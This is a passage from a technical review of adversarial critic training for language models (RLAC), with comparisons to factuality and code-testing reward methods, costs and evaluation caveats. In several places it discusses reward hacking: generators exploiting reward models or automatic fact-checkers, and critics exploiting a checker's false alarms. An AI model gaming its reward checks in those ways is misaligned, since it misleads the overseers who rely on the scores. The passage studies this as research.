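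The formula overestimates how many prompts yield a pair when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose half the people are obscure, with a pass rate of 0.01, and half are famous, with a pass rate of 0.79. The average is still 0.4, but only about half the prompts yield a pair. The average pass rate can therefore look healthy even when the generator learns almost nothing from a large group of prompts.

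Increasing the number of objections per answer, $N$, has opposite effects on the two models. For the critic, the same formula applies with $N$ in place of $K$ and the critic's success rate in place of $p$. If 40% of its objections succeed, the critic gets a pair for 48% of answers with two objections each, and for 84% with four. With only one objection per answer, no pair can be formed for equation 6, so the critic can't train.

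Extra objections make it harder for the generator's answers to pass. In Wu and colleagues' biography training, about 60% of the disputed claims survived the check by round 16. If the four results for an answer were independent, it would pass all four only 13% of the time, and 75% of prompts would yield a pair. If the critic raised the same objection four times, the pass rate would stay at 60%, and 99% of prompts would yield a pair. The real figures presumably lie between these.

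### A critic that is too strong or too weak

The generator has little to learn from at either end of the table. A critic far too strong for it defeats all ten answers, and one far too weak lets all ten pass. Training works best when the critic defeats a fair share of the answers.

The two problems differ in the quality of the few pairs that remain. An answer that gets past a strong critic is probably good, so the pair is trustworthy, but one that gets past a weak critic may be as faulty as the rejected answer, as with answer 3 in the worked round. A developer who sees few pairs should therefore check which case in the table applies before changing anything. If the critic is strong, sampling more answers or requiring each to survive fewer objections would help. If it is weak, it needs more training or more objections.

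A critic also stops learning when its objections always succeed or always fail. If 95% of them succeed, only 19% of answers give it a pair when $N = 4$. This may slow a critic that has got ahead of the generator, but it doesn't guarantee recovery, because the generator also gets few pairs at that point.

Uninformative batches can be common in related systems that train a rubric generator instead of a critic. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, switching between the policy and rubric generator roles every fixed number of steps. At most of the checkpoints, all eight answers received the same score for 27% to 32% of prompts. By step 1,000 this had risen to 44%. In their improved system the overall share was 24.5%, and in 95.5% of those batches every answer had scored at least 0.8. The criteria had become too easy,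 which is the weak end of the table. A critic rewarded for failures has more incentive to avoid weak criteria, but it is also more likely to reach the opposite end of the table.

The simplest remedy is to discard batches of answers that all received the same score and keep sampling. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) did this until every training step had 64 prompts whose answers received different scores. This keeps each update informative, but it requires generating more answers and shifts training away from the hardest prompts, which rarely produce a success.

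### DPO or GRPO

Wu and colleagues chose DPO because it is simple and stable and needs no separate tuning of reward scales or drift penalties. It is reasonable to expect the method to work with GRPO too, but their biography runs all used DPO and so didn't test this.

In practice, the two algorithms differ mainly in how they use the four verdicts. DPO pairs need only a label, so an answer is rejected whether it fails one check or all four. GRPO can use the fraction of checks an answer passes. In the worked round, with invalid objections counted as passes, the fractions are 0.5, 1, 1, 0 and 0.75, which would give GRPO advantages of −0.40, +0.94, +0.94, −1.74 and +0.27.

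This ranks the answers more finely. But answer 5 gets a positive advantage even though the validator confirmed a false claim in it, so training would make that answer more likely. With the all-or-nothing label, GRPO would give an advantage of +1.22 to answers 2 and 3 and −0.82 to the rest.

The fraction fits Equation 4 better, because it directly estimates the equation's average of the check results over the critic's objections. Requiring an answer to survive all four objections is a stricter objective. With a perfect critic the two would agree, since every objection to a faulty answer would succeed. With a real critic, a developer has to choose between the fraction, which gives a denser signal but sometimes rewards faulty answers, and the stricter requirement, which more often gives no signal.

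GRPO also needs large enough groups for both the generator and the critic. Four objections per answer is a small sample for estimating an average and a standard deviation. Li and colleagues used groups of eight for both rubrics and answers, as did Chen and colleagues.

### One set of weights or two

In RLAC the generator and the critic start as copies of the same model and then train separately. Full training with the common Adam optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 130 GB, plus memory for intermediate results. Keeping both models loaded doubles this. The reference models don't have to stay loaded throughout training. Each is the model from the start of the round, so an implementation can compute its probabilities for all the pairs once, store them, and unload the model.

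Sharing weights avoids much of this overhead, since one network plays both roles and the prompt determines which. Li and colleagues trained a generator and a rubric generator with shared weights and with separate weights. Both generators averaged 69.3 across twelve benchmarks, and sharing halved the memory. The separate rubric generator ranked answers somewhat better on a standard test (48.4 against 46.0), but the generator it trained was no better. *EvoRubric* (2026) also trains one model to write both answers and criteria, while Ding and colleagues use a shared backbone with a separate small adapter for each role.

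These results may not carry over to RLAC, where the generator's and critic's rewards are exactly opposed. In EvoLM, the rubric generator is rewarded for helping a judge separate better answers from worse ones, not for making the answer generator fail. Sharing one network between RLAC's generator and critic might help, since learning to spot a false date could help the network avoid writing one. But an update that improves one role could damage the other, and the developer could no longer freeze or slow the training of one without affecting the other.

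The critic should probably not be much smaller than the generator. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a critic to tell a model's real reasoning from imitations, and first used a smaller model, assuming it would be enough. Within a few hundred steps, the smaller critic had learned shortcuts that scored well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator. The evidence is one brief report on a different task, and the training setup had no validator. RLAC's validator would stop most such shortcuts from earning a reward, but it can't supply knowledge that a small critic lacks.

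### How often to update the critic

The critic's update is optional in Algorithm 1. Without it, the critic stays fixed and the generator can learn to evade it. Updating the critic every round lets it adapt as the generator changes, but it starts each round having trained only on answers from before the generator's latest update.

Li and colleagues varied how many steps each role trained before switching:

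| Steps before switching | Generator's average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9 |
| 10 | 68.5 |
| 20 | 68.6 |
| 50 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 68.7 |

The differences are small, though very frequent switching did worst. Each step used 512 answers, so 50 steps used 25,600. A round of RLAC's biography training uses 1,200. By this measure, RLAC switches more often than the 10-step setting, and nobody has tested whether it would do better with longer phases. An adversarial critic may need faster updates than a rubric generator, because the model writing the answers can gain reward by shifting towards errors the critic misses.

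The training schedule can also adapt to progress during the run. Chen and colleagues trained the generator until too many batches had high and nearly identical scores, then trained the rubric generator until its reward stopped improving. This schedule averaged 73.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for fixed phases of 50 steps and 71.4 for phases of random length. Setting shorter target lengths for both phases also lowered the score to 71.4. The gain over the fixed schedule evidently did not come from more training of the rubric generator, which had received 200 updates at the comparison point, compared with 500 under the fixed schedule. The generator had received 500 updates in both cases.

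A version for RLAC could train the critic when most answers pass and pause it when almost none do. The validator already provides the pass rate, so the rule would need no extra measurements. But a critic trained only on recent answers may still lose its ability to catch old mistakes, which the generator could then start making again. Code-A1, which trains a code writer against a test writer, stores past failures, which can guard against this.

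### The cost of the critic

Wu and colleagues measure efficiency in validator calls, which excludes the work of producing the objections. In one round of biography training, the generator writes 1,200 texts and the critic writes 4,800 objections. If an eight-sentence biography takes about 250 tokens and an objection about 60, the generator produces 300,000 tokens and the critic 288,000, so the critic nearly doubles the amount of text generated. The critic must also read every biography and requires its own training updates.

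For code, the call count is even less informative. A round with 2,000 problems involves 16,000 programs and 32,000 proposed tests, and the critic has to reason about possible bugs before it writes each test. Running a test usually takes very little compute by comparison, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The count therefore covers running the tests, which takes the least compute, but omits the critic's reasoning, which may be one of the most compute-intensive parts of the process.

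Part of this arises because the critic sees the answer and so must write new objections for each one. In the system of Chen and colleagues, one rubric serves all eight answers to a prompt, so updating the generator on 64 prompts requires 64 rubrics. A critic that raised four objections to each answer would write 2,048 texts for the same batch. The gap narrows when both models are trained, because updating the rubric generator takes another 512 rubrics and 1,024 judgements, whereas RLAC reuses the objections it already has. Whether RLAC saves money overall depends on how much each check costs. A great deal of critic computation can be justified when the check is a slow lookup or a human review, but not when it is a unit test that runs in milliseconds, unless the critic finds bugs that tests requiring less computation would miss.

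## Factual text: one targeted check against checking every claim

Software can check every factual claim in a biography. Wu and colleagues trained some models by checking every claim and others with RLAC, in which a critic picks one claim to check. The RLAC models were slightly more accurate, and in the largest comparison they needed less than a fifth as many checks. The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving in checks, because it is small and comes from a single automatic metric.

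### Scoring a text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the usual measure of factual accuracy for long texts, which is the share of a text's claims that a trusted source supports. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in a text $y$, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the source, usually Wikipedia, the text's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{c \in A_y}\mathbf{1}\{c \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{K}\}$$

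A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers, so refusing to answer does not lower the score. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Its score fell from 80% for people who appear often in training text to 16% for the most obscure.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography because the average text contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, and its best variants came within two points of the human score. They acknowledge that the tool is less reliable on individual claims than on averages, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out.

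Every claim has equal weight, so double counting can greatly distort the score. If the singer Aaron Kwok had never acted, four of the seven claims in the sample sentence about him would be false, because four of them mention acting or film. A wrong birth year would usually make only one claim false. In a biography with 30 claims, the acting error would lower the score by 0.13 and the wrong birth year by 0.03, only because of how the model split the sentence. Overlap also lets padding raise the score. A text with ten claims, two of them false, scores 0.80. Adding one true sentence that splits into seven claims raises it to 0.88 without correcting either error.

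Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore to train models with a method called FactTune-FS. The model writes ten biographies of each person, and FActScore rates each one. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, FactTune-FS raised Llama-2-7B's correct claims per biography from 12.2 to 17.1 and reduced false ones from 5.2 to 2.0.

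FactTune-FS can form up to 45 preference pairs from ten biographies, whereas RLAC's pass-or-fail labels give at most 25, when five pass and five fail. Each FactTune-FS score also averages about 30 verdicts, so random mistakes by the checker partly cancel, while an RLAC label depends on at most four verdicts.

### RLAC on biographies and medical answers

Wu and colleagues drew their 120 training topics and 50 test topics from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write biographies of four or eight sentences. The baselines were FactTune-FS, which they ran for several rounds, as they did RLAC, and ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model.

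| | 4B, four sentences | 4B, eight sentences | 8B, four sentences | 8B, eight sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.610 | 0.619 | 0.696 | 0.653 |
| ArmoRM | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.654 | 0.723 |
| FactTune-FS | 0.754 | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.867 |
| RLAC | 0.776 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.889 |
| Checks, FactTune-FS | 214,911 | 341,657 | 168,735 | 438,949 |
| Checks, RLAC | 57,600 | 48,000 | 38,400 | 76,800 |

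RLAC had the highest FActScore in all four settings, but FactTune-FS, which also checks facts, achieved most of the same improvement over the untrained model. In the eight-sentence runs on the 8B model, FactTune-FS cut the error rate by 62% and RLAC cut it by 68%. The average RLAC biography contained fewer false claims than the average FactTune-FS biography (3.0 against 3.8), but also fewer correct ones (24.3 against 25.1). RLAC also produced fewer claims of both kinds in both four-sentence settings.

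Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-sentence experiment on the 4B model with three random seeds. RLAC averaged 0.831 (standard deviation 0.016), FactTune-FS 0.793 (0.017), and ArmoRM 0.705 (0.013). With three runs each, the gap between RLAC and FactTune-FS is borderline statistically significant. RLAC no longer led in correct claims, averaging 21.5 against 21.7 for FactTune-FS.

They also built a medical set from 170 common conditions with Wikipedia pages, split in the same way, and trained the 4B model to write eight-sentence answers. The untrained model already scored 0.909, which left little room for improvement. RLAC reached 0.955 and FactTune-FS 0.945. ArmoRM reached 0.937, which is surprisingly high for a method that doesn't check answers against a source. RLAC used 76,800 checks and FactTune-FS used 524,329. RLAC cut false claims per answer from 3.4 to 1.7, and FactTune-FS cut them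 to 2.0. The difference between these two methods is about 16 false claims across all 50 test conditions.

Another run used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and critic. Accuracy again rose during training, and RLAC again used fewer checks than FactTune-FS, so the result is unlikely to be specific to the Qwen models.

Wu and colleagues also plotted FActScore against the generator's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. As RLAC's generator diverged, its score rose from 0.653 to 0.889. ArmoRM's generator also diverged but gained much less accuracy, which they interpret as reward hacking. The plot shows that ArmoRM's score is a poor guide to factual precision, but it can't rule out reward hacking by RLAC's generator, because FActScore also supplies RLAC's reward. A generator that had learned to exploit FActScore's checker would produce the same rising curve.

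### Where the saving comes from

RLAC makes 4,800 checks per round, and its largest run lasted 16 rounds. FactTune-FS checks every claim in the same number of biographies, which takes roughly 20,400 checks per round for four-sentence texts and 36,000 for eight-sentence texts. At the eight-sentence rate, its 438,949 checks correspond to about 12 rounds.

| | Four sentences | Eight sentences |
|---|---|---|
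| Saving per round | 4.3 times | 7.5 times |
| Saving over the whole run, 4B | 3.7 times | 7.1 times |
| Saving over the whole run, 8B | 4.4 times | 5.7 times |

The saving grows with length because RLAC makes four checks per round however long the text is. For a report with 100 claims, it would make 25 times fewer checks per round than checking every claim. This assumes four objections would still be enough, and Wu and colleagues tested nothing longer than eight sentences.

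A fairer comparison counts the checks each method needs to reach the same quality. To reach a FActScore of 0.84 with the 8B model, RLAC needed about 67,000 checks and FactTune-FS about 368,000, or 5.5 times as many. But RLAC took 14 rounds to reach that score and FactTune-FS only about ten, so RLAC's generator had to write roughly 16,800 biographies, compared with about 12,000 for FactTune-FS. RLAC probably needed the extra rounds because it had fewer pairs and its critic was weak early in training.

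RLAC's critic has to generate objections, but FactTune-FS also needs a language model to split each biography into claims. Thirty claims of ten tokens each make 300 tokens, while four objections of about 60 tokens each make 240. On these rough figures, the critic generates no more text than the splitter it replaces, so the main additional computation in RLAC is training the critic.

These experiments omit a simple baseline, in which FactTune-FS checks four randomly chosen claims per biography and uses the share that pass. This would need exactly as many checks as RLAC. If two biographies have 30 claims each, with six false in one and ten in the other, four random checks on each would rank the better one higher 51% of the time, tie the two 30% of the time and rank the better one lower 18% of the time. Without the ties, 74% of the pairs would be ranked correctly, which is a usable training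 signal that needs no critic.

Random checking gets worse as the generator improves. If one biography has two false claims and the other has none, checking four random claims in each produces a tie 75% of the time. A critic that finds an error 60% of the time with a single objection would do much better. The critic should therefore matter most late in training, while random sampling might provide much of the saving early on. Comparing RLAC with random checking would show how much of its efficiency comes from choosing claims well and how much comes from checking fewer of them.

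### How far the scores can be trusted

FActScore's checker supplied the verdicts during training and then graded the results, so a generator can raise its score by learning to write claims the checker tends to accept, even if they are false. FactTune-FS has the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is reasonably fair, but the measured gains of both over the untrained model may be too large.

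Tian and colleagues paid people to check the biographies and medical answers against Wikipedia. The gain for biographies was 26 percentage points according to the human raters and 25 according to FActScore. For medical answers, it was 18 points according to the raters and 27 according to FActScore. FactTune-FS therefore produced real improvements, but FActScore overstated the medical gain by about half. Wu and colleagues report no such human check for RLAC, and its margin over FactTune-FS is only one to four points. RLAC may also need a human check more, because its critic can learn to exploit the automatic checker's false alarms.

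A small version of the check takes little work. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which also uses one model for both rewards and testing, compares that model's verdicts with those of human annotators and leading closed models on 200 outputs from before and after training.

The source used to check claims also has a large effect on the scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five factuality training methods, though not RLAC or FactTune-FS. They scored the results with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only checkable claims and checks them by web search. When they instead checked the generated biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that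 the web search had supported. A generator trained against Wikipedia may therefore learn to repeat what the articles contain and leave out other true facts.

In a human audit of 300 claims, among those on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore isn't RLAC's validator, so these rates don't transfer directly. But they suggest that wrongly rejecting claims is the more common mistake in this sort of tool, and RLAC's critic searches for claims that the validator will reject.

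ArmoRM is a weak representative of reward models in this test. Its developers trained it on ratings of several qualities, including truthfulness, and it has no access to Wikipedia. In the four-sentence runs on the 4B model, training with ArmoRM raised the number of claims per biography from 16.5 to 23.2, adding both correct and false ones. A reward model trained to predict FActScore's verdicts would have been a stronger comparison. The results therefore support checking facts over using a general quality score, but not over using reward models in general.

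The test set is also small. If Wu and colleagues scored one biography for each of the 50 test topics, each method produced about 1,400 claims in the eight-sentence runs on the 8B model. RLAC's lead of 0.022 is then less than two standard errors, even if every claim is treated as independent. The number of training rounds also varied between settings. If test scores influenced when training stopped, the reported results would be slightly too high.

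Precision can also rise because a model makes fewer claims, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score. In RLAC's eight-sentence runs on the 8B model, the number of claims fell from 34.5 to 27.4, but correct claims rose from 22.5 to 24.3, so the generator didn't improve merely by leaving things out. Fixing the number of sentences probably helped limit omissions.

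The counts still don't measure whether the claims are worth reading, and none of the following problems would lower a FActScore. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate text about Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. Tian and colleagues found that their trained model wrote accurate biographies that were sometimes out of chronological order, and GPT-4 usually rated the trained models' texts as less conversational. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, about two fifths of the long answers contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt.

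### Checking a whole answer at once

Newer methods avoid the main drawback of FactTune-FS (2023) by checking the whole answer in one step. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposed the binary retrieval-augmented reward. The system finds web pages for each prompt before training starts. During training, it retrieves the eight passages that best match an answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer against all eight at once. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. This reward is close to RLAC's definition of a correct answer, but it doesn't need a critic to search for a failure.

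Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on real users' prompts. A reward based on checking the whole answer at once reduced the share of false claims in the model's biographies from 76% to 46%, while a reward based on checking claims one by one reduced it to 52%. The whole-answer check also ran two to four times faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the whole-answer reward and to 42.2 with the claim-by-claim reward. Chen and colleagues found that the claim-by-claim reward encouraged vague, safe statements and irrelevant true ones.

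These scores can't be compared with RLAC's because the two tests use different biography subjects, instructions and checkers. Untrained Qwen3-8B gets about 24% of its claims right in this test and 65% in the one by Wu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also trained on general prompts and tested on biographies, while Wu and colleagues trained and tested RLAC on the same kind of text, which makes large gains easier.

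RLAC makes four checks per answer and the whole-answer method makes one, so RLAC loses its advantage if the measure is the number of calls. But each whole-answer check is longer, with eight passages of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens of evidence. The claim-by-claim baseline that Chen and colleagues used has four passages of 256 tokens per claim, or 1,024 tokens. Four targeted checks with those settings would also use 4,096 tokens. On this estimate, the two methods process about the same amount of evidence, but RLAC also has to train a critic.

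### What strict rewards leave out

The whole-answer reward encourages omission more strongly than RLAC's results suggest. After training, biographies from Chen and colleagues' model contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. In an ablation with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the answers became too short to be useful.

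In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what such answers lose. For each prompt, language models listed the key points that a good answer should cover. The researchers then trained three versions of Qwen3-4B. The first received a reward of 1 only if every sentence in its answer was supported. The second was rewarded only for covering the key points, and the third for a mixture of 50% support, 40% coverage and 10% preference over an answer from the untrained model.

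| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Strict support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The strict reward also lowered the model's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, whereas the mixture raised it to 29.2%. RLAC's objective is equally strict, and its only protection against omission is the instruction to write a fixed number of sentences. A developer who removed that instruction to train on ordinary prompts would probably need a reward for coverage too.

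*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) builds such a reward into its formula. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer beats a reference answer}\}$$

The logarithm rewards detail, but each further claim adds less. Suppose one answer has 24 supported claims out of 27 and another has eight out of eight. The first term alone favours the short answer, 0.89 against 0.86. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value that Wang and colleagues chose for their own version, the longer answer scores higher, 1.18 against 1.11. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a factual checklist for each prompt before training and adds separate rewards for general quality and for avoiding excessive length.

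### Whether the critic would keep its advantage

Some of the newer results have proved hard to repeat. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with the claim-by-claim and whole-answer rewards. Their measure combined precision with the number of supported claims, so a short answer could not score well on precision alone. They also tested their own method, which teaches a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable steps. The table gives the averages over five benchmarks.

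| Model | Untrained | Claim-by-claim reward | Whole-answer reward | Marking reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward improved the two smaller Qwen models much, although both models had improved greatly in Chen and colleagues' tests. This is probably due in part to the measure, because a model that only removes false claims gains precision but no supported claims. Luo and colleagues' method did better on every model. It used supervised training on answers that GPT-5 had revised, so it needs neither a critic nor a reward during training.

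Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of their five methods and scored the results in the same way. None of the methods improved substantially on the untrained model. One of them, FLAME, applies DPO to answers ranked by their share of supported claims, as FactTune-FS does. The model trained with FLAME had a precision of 0.338 on biographies, against 0.351 before training. Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained each method only once, so some of the methods may work better than this. But no one has yet tested RLAC this way, on a shared benchmark with a checker that played no part in its training.

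RLAC's saving over FactTune-FS would therefore probably not carry over to a comparison with whole-answer checking. Its accuracy advantage might, for two reasons. First, an objection to one claim gives the validator something specific to look up, whereas a search based on a whole biography can miss the one passage that exposes a wrong date. Second, a strict whole-answer reward needs some answers without errors, and these can be very rare. If 65% of a model's claims are true and a biography contains 34 of them, fewer than one biography in a million would have no errors, assuming errors are independent. Wang and colleagues found that when models wrote biographies from memory, the share with no unsupported sentence stayed near zero under every reward they tried.

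Chen and colleagues' reward is more lenient, since it penalises only contradictions, not unsupported claims. RLAC can still train a model under the stricter standard. Even if the critic picked its four claims at random, about 18% of such biographies would pass all four checks, and 87% of prompts would yield at least one training pair. The critic is most likely to be worth using for texts like these, where almost every answer contains an error and each check takes a lot of computation.

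## Code: critics that write failing tests

Unlike the claims in a biography, the possible inputs to most programs are too numerous to list. A function that adds two 32-bit integers accepts about 18 quintillion pairs, and a computer testing a million pairs a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. A function that accepts a list of any length has infinitely many possible inputs. Analyzing the code instead doesn't work in general, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. The usual alternative to a critic is therefore a fixed set of tests, which takes little compute to run but covers only the inputs its writer thought of.

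### One input as a criterion

In RLAC, a criterion for code is that the program gives the right output for one particular input. The critic writes only the input, and a reference solution supplies the expected output.

In the canvas-resizing example from Wu and colleagues, whether a test exposes the bug depends on its input. The generated program erases a grid of empty and filled pixels whenever it resizes it. The untrained critic missed this because it tested an empty canvas, which had no filled pixels to erase, while the trained critic exposed the bug by testing a filled 2×2 canvas.

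Enlarging a random 2×2 canvas would almost always expose this bug, because 15 of the 16 possible canvases contain a filled pixel. The example is therefore decent evidence that training makes the critic's tests less wasteful, but not that the critic finds bugs other methods miss. The task is also slightly ambiguous, because its description specifies empty pixels in the new area but never explicitly states that the old pixels should be kept. The trained critic's output included an argument that they should be, as in a normal drawing application, but this doesn't affect the verdict, which depends only on the reference solution's output.

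### RLAC against AceCoder

AceCoder, an earlier project on reinforcement learning for code, supplied the training problems and both baselines. AceCoder-Rule runs each program on the dataset's own tests and gives a pass-or-fail reward. AceCoder-RM uses a reward model trained on about 300,000 pairs of better and worse programs. Both methods trained on about 22,000 hard problems, while Wu and colleagues trained RLAC on a random 2,000 of them. The scores below are the percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt. The averages cover nine benchmark scores, and the other rows are those where RLAC did not lead outright.

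| | Untrained | AceCoder-RM | AceCoder-Rule | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, average** | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Instruct, full | 40.2 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 42.1 |
| BigCodeBench-Instruct, hard | 14.2 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.7 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, average** | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| MBPP | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
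| BigCodeBench-Instruct, full | 41.8 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| BigCodeBench-Instruct, hard | 20.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

RLAC had the best average with both starting models and led on six of the nine scores each time. AceCoder-Rule was about a point ahead on the full BigCodeBench-Instruct set, which describes each task in a short plain-language instruction. One of RLAC's scores fell and another didn't change, although Wu and colleagues write that it improves performance on all benchmarks.

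RLAC's margins over AceCoder-Rule are small, at 0.9 and 0.7 points. On HumanEval, RLAC scored 93.3 with the Instruct model and AceCoder-Rule scored 90.9, a difference of only four problems out of 164. Switching to reference solutions from GPT-4o lowered RLAC's HumanEval score by two problems, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Wu and colleagues repeated their biography experiment with different random seeds but report no repeats for code. The evidence that RLAC can match a fixed test suite with far fewer training problems is stronger than the evidence that it beats one.

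AceCoder-RM made the Base model worse on average. Wu and colleagues attribute its failures to reward hacking, because the reward model learned from a dataset with faulty tests and could not adapt as the generator changed. Their explanation is plausible, but the same reward model also produced the best MBPP score in the table.

### Where the 97.5% saving comes from

Wu and colleagues count 192,000 tests for RLAC and about 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule, a reduction of 97.5%, or a factor of 41. This factor is the product of two others, the number of problems and the number of tests per problem:

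$$\frac{7{,}860{,}000}{192{,}000} \;\approx\; \frac{22{,}000 \text{ problems}}{2{,}000 \text{ problems}} \times \frac{357 \text{ tests per problem}}{96 \text{ tests per problem}} \;\approx\; 11 \times 3.7$$

Most of the saving therefore comes from using fewer problems. If AceCoder-Rule had used 2,000 problems at its own rate of testing, it would have run about 715,000 tests, and RLAC's saving would have been 73%. Wu and colleagues don't report how well AceCoder-Rule does with 2,000 problems, so it's unclear whether RLAC can use fewer problems because of its critic or because a small sample is enough for any method.

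The count probably also leaves out half of RLAC's program runs. The validator must run each proposed test on the reference solution as well as on the generated program, whereas the dataset's tests come with stored answers. Counting runs instead of tests would reduce the factor from 41 to about 20.

None of this matters much in practice, because unit tests take so little compute that the ICLR version of the paper reports the count only for completeness. The reason to use a critic for code has to be that it finds bugs a fixed test suite misses, and RLAC's small lead in the averages modestly supports this.

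### Test writers that predict the answer

RLAC's critic is useful only where a reference solution can supply the expected outputs. Several related systems train a model to write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output, which developers can use on problems that have no reference solution.

UTRL, the system in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains two models against each other. The test writer earns reward for exposing faults in the code writer's programs, and the code writer earns reward for passing the tests. The training data pair each instruction with a reference program but contain no human-written tests. Qwen3-4B trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the code writer matched a code writer trained on ground-truth tests.

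Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *ATGEN* that tests are much harder to write when the writer must also predict the output. Their test writer reads a problem and a buggy program. It earns one reward if its expected output matches a reference solution's, another if the buggy program then fails, and a third for correct formatting. Its opponent is an untrained GPT-4o-mini that samples ordinary solutions, and the system looks for one that passes the current test but fails the human-written tests. Li and colleagues chose this over asking for deliberate bugs, which might not resemble the mistakes that models really make.

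The 7-billion-parameter ATGen model wrote a correct test that exposed the bug in 37.0% of 911 cases. GPT-4-turbo did so in 23.4%, and UTGen, an earlier system that learned from a fixed set of examples, in 16.2%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The same model reached 34.0% when trained without the changing supply of bugs, so the adversarial part added about 27 cases.

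Li and colleagues also varied the reward in the version without an adversary:

| What the reward covers | Correct expected output | Input breaks the program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output and a damaging input, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only a correct test that exposes the bug | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |

The inputs that break programs are often unusual cases whose correct outputs are hard to predict, so getting better at finding such inputs meant getting worse at predicting their outputs, and vice versa. About 30% of tests were usable either way. If a reference solution had filled in the outputs, as in RLAC, the first model's success rate would have been 62.6%. It therefore seems wasteful, when training a code writer, to make the critic predict outputs that a reference solution can supply.

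### Judging tests without a reference program

CURE removes the need for a reference program but keeps trusted tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, use one model in both roles, and it writes tests from the task description alone. For each task it samples 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. The dataset's trusted tests determine the code reward, which is the number of them that a program passes. A program that passes them all counts as correct, and the system uses these labels to score each generated test:

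$$R_{\text{test}} = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail it} & \text{if every correct program passes it} \\ -\,\text{number of wrong programs that pass it} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct. A test that all six pass and seven of the wrong ones fail earns 7. A trivial test that every program passes earns 0. A mistaken test that rejects a correct program and accepts four wrong ones earns −4. But a mistaken test that every program fails earns 0, no worse than the trivial test. If none of the sampled programs is correct, which must be common on hard problems, the system has nothing to check a test against.

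The reward comes from an analysis of a common way to use generated tests, which is to sample several programs and keep the one that passes the most tests. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is correct. Let $p_{01}$ be the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that it passes a mistaken one. If the tests are independent, the method becomes reliable as their number $m$ grows only when

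$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

The chance of failing to rank a correct program above a wrong one then shrinks roughly as $e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$ or faster. With CURE's reward, $p_{01}$ was 36.5% and $p_{00}$ was 9.1%. If 80% of the tests are correct, $\mu$ is 0.49, and by this bound about 100 tests are enough for 95% reliability. With a simpler reward, based only on whether all the correct programs passed, more wrong programs passed too ($p_{01}$ was 42.2% and $p_{00}$ was 14.7%).

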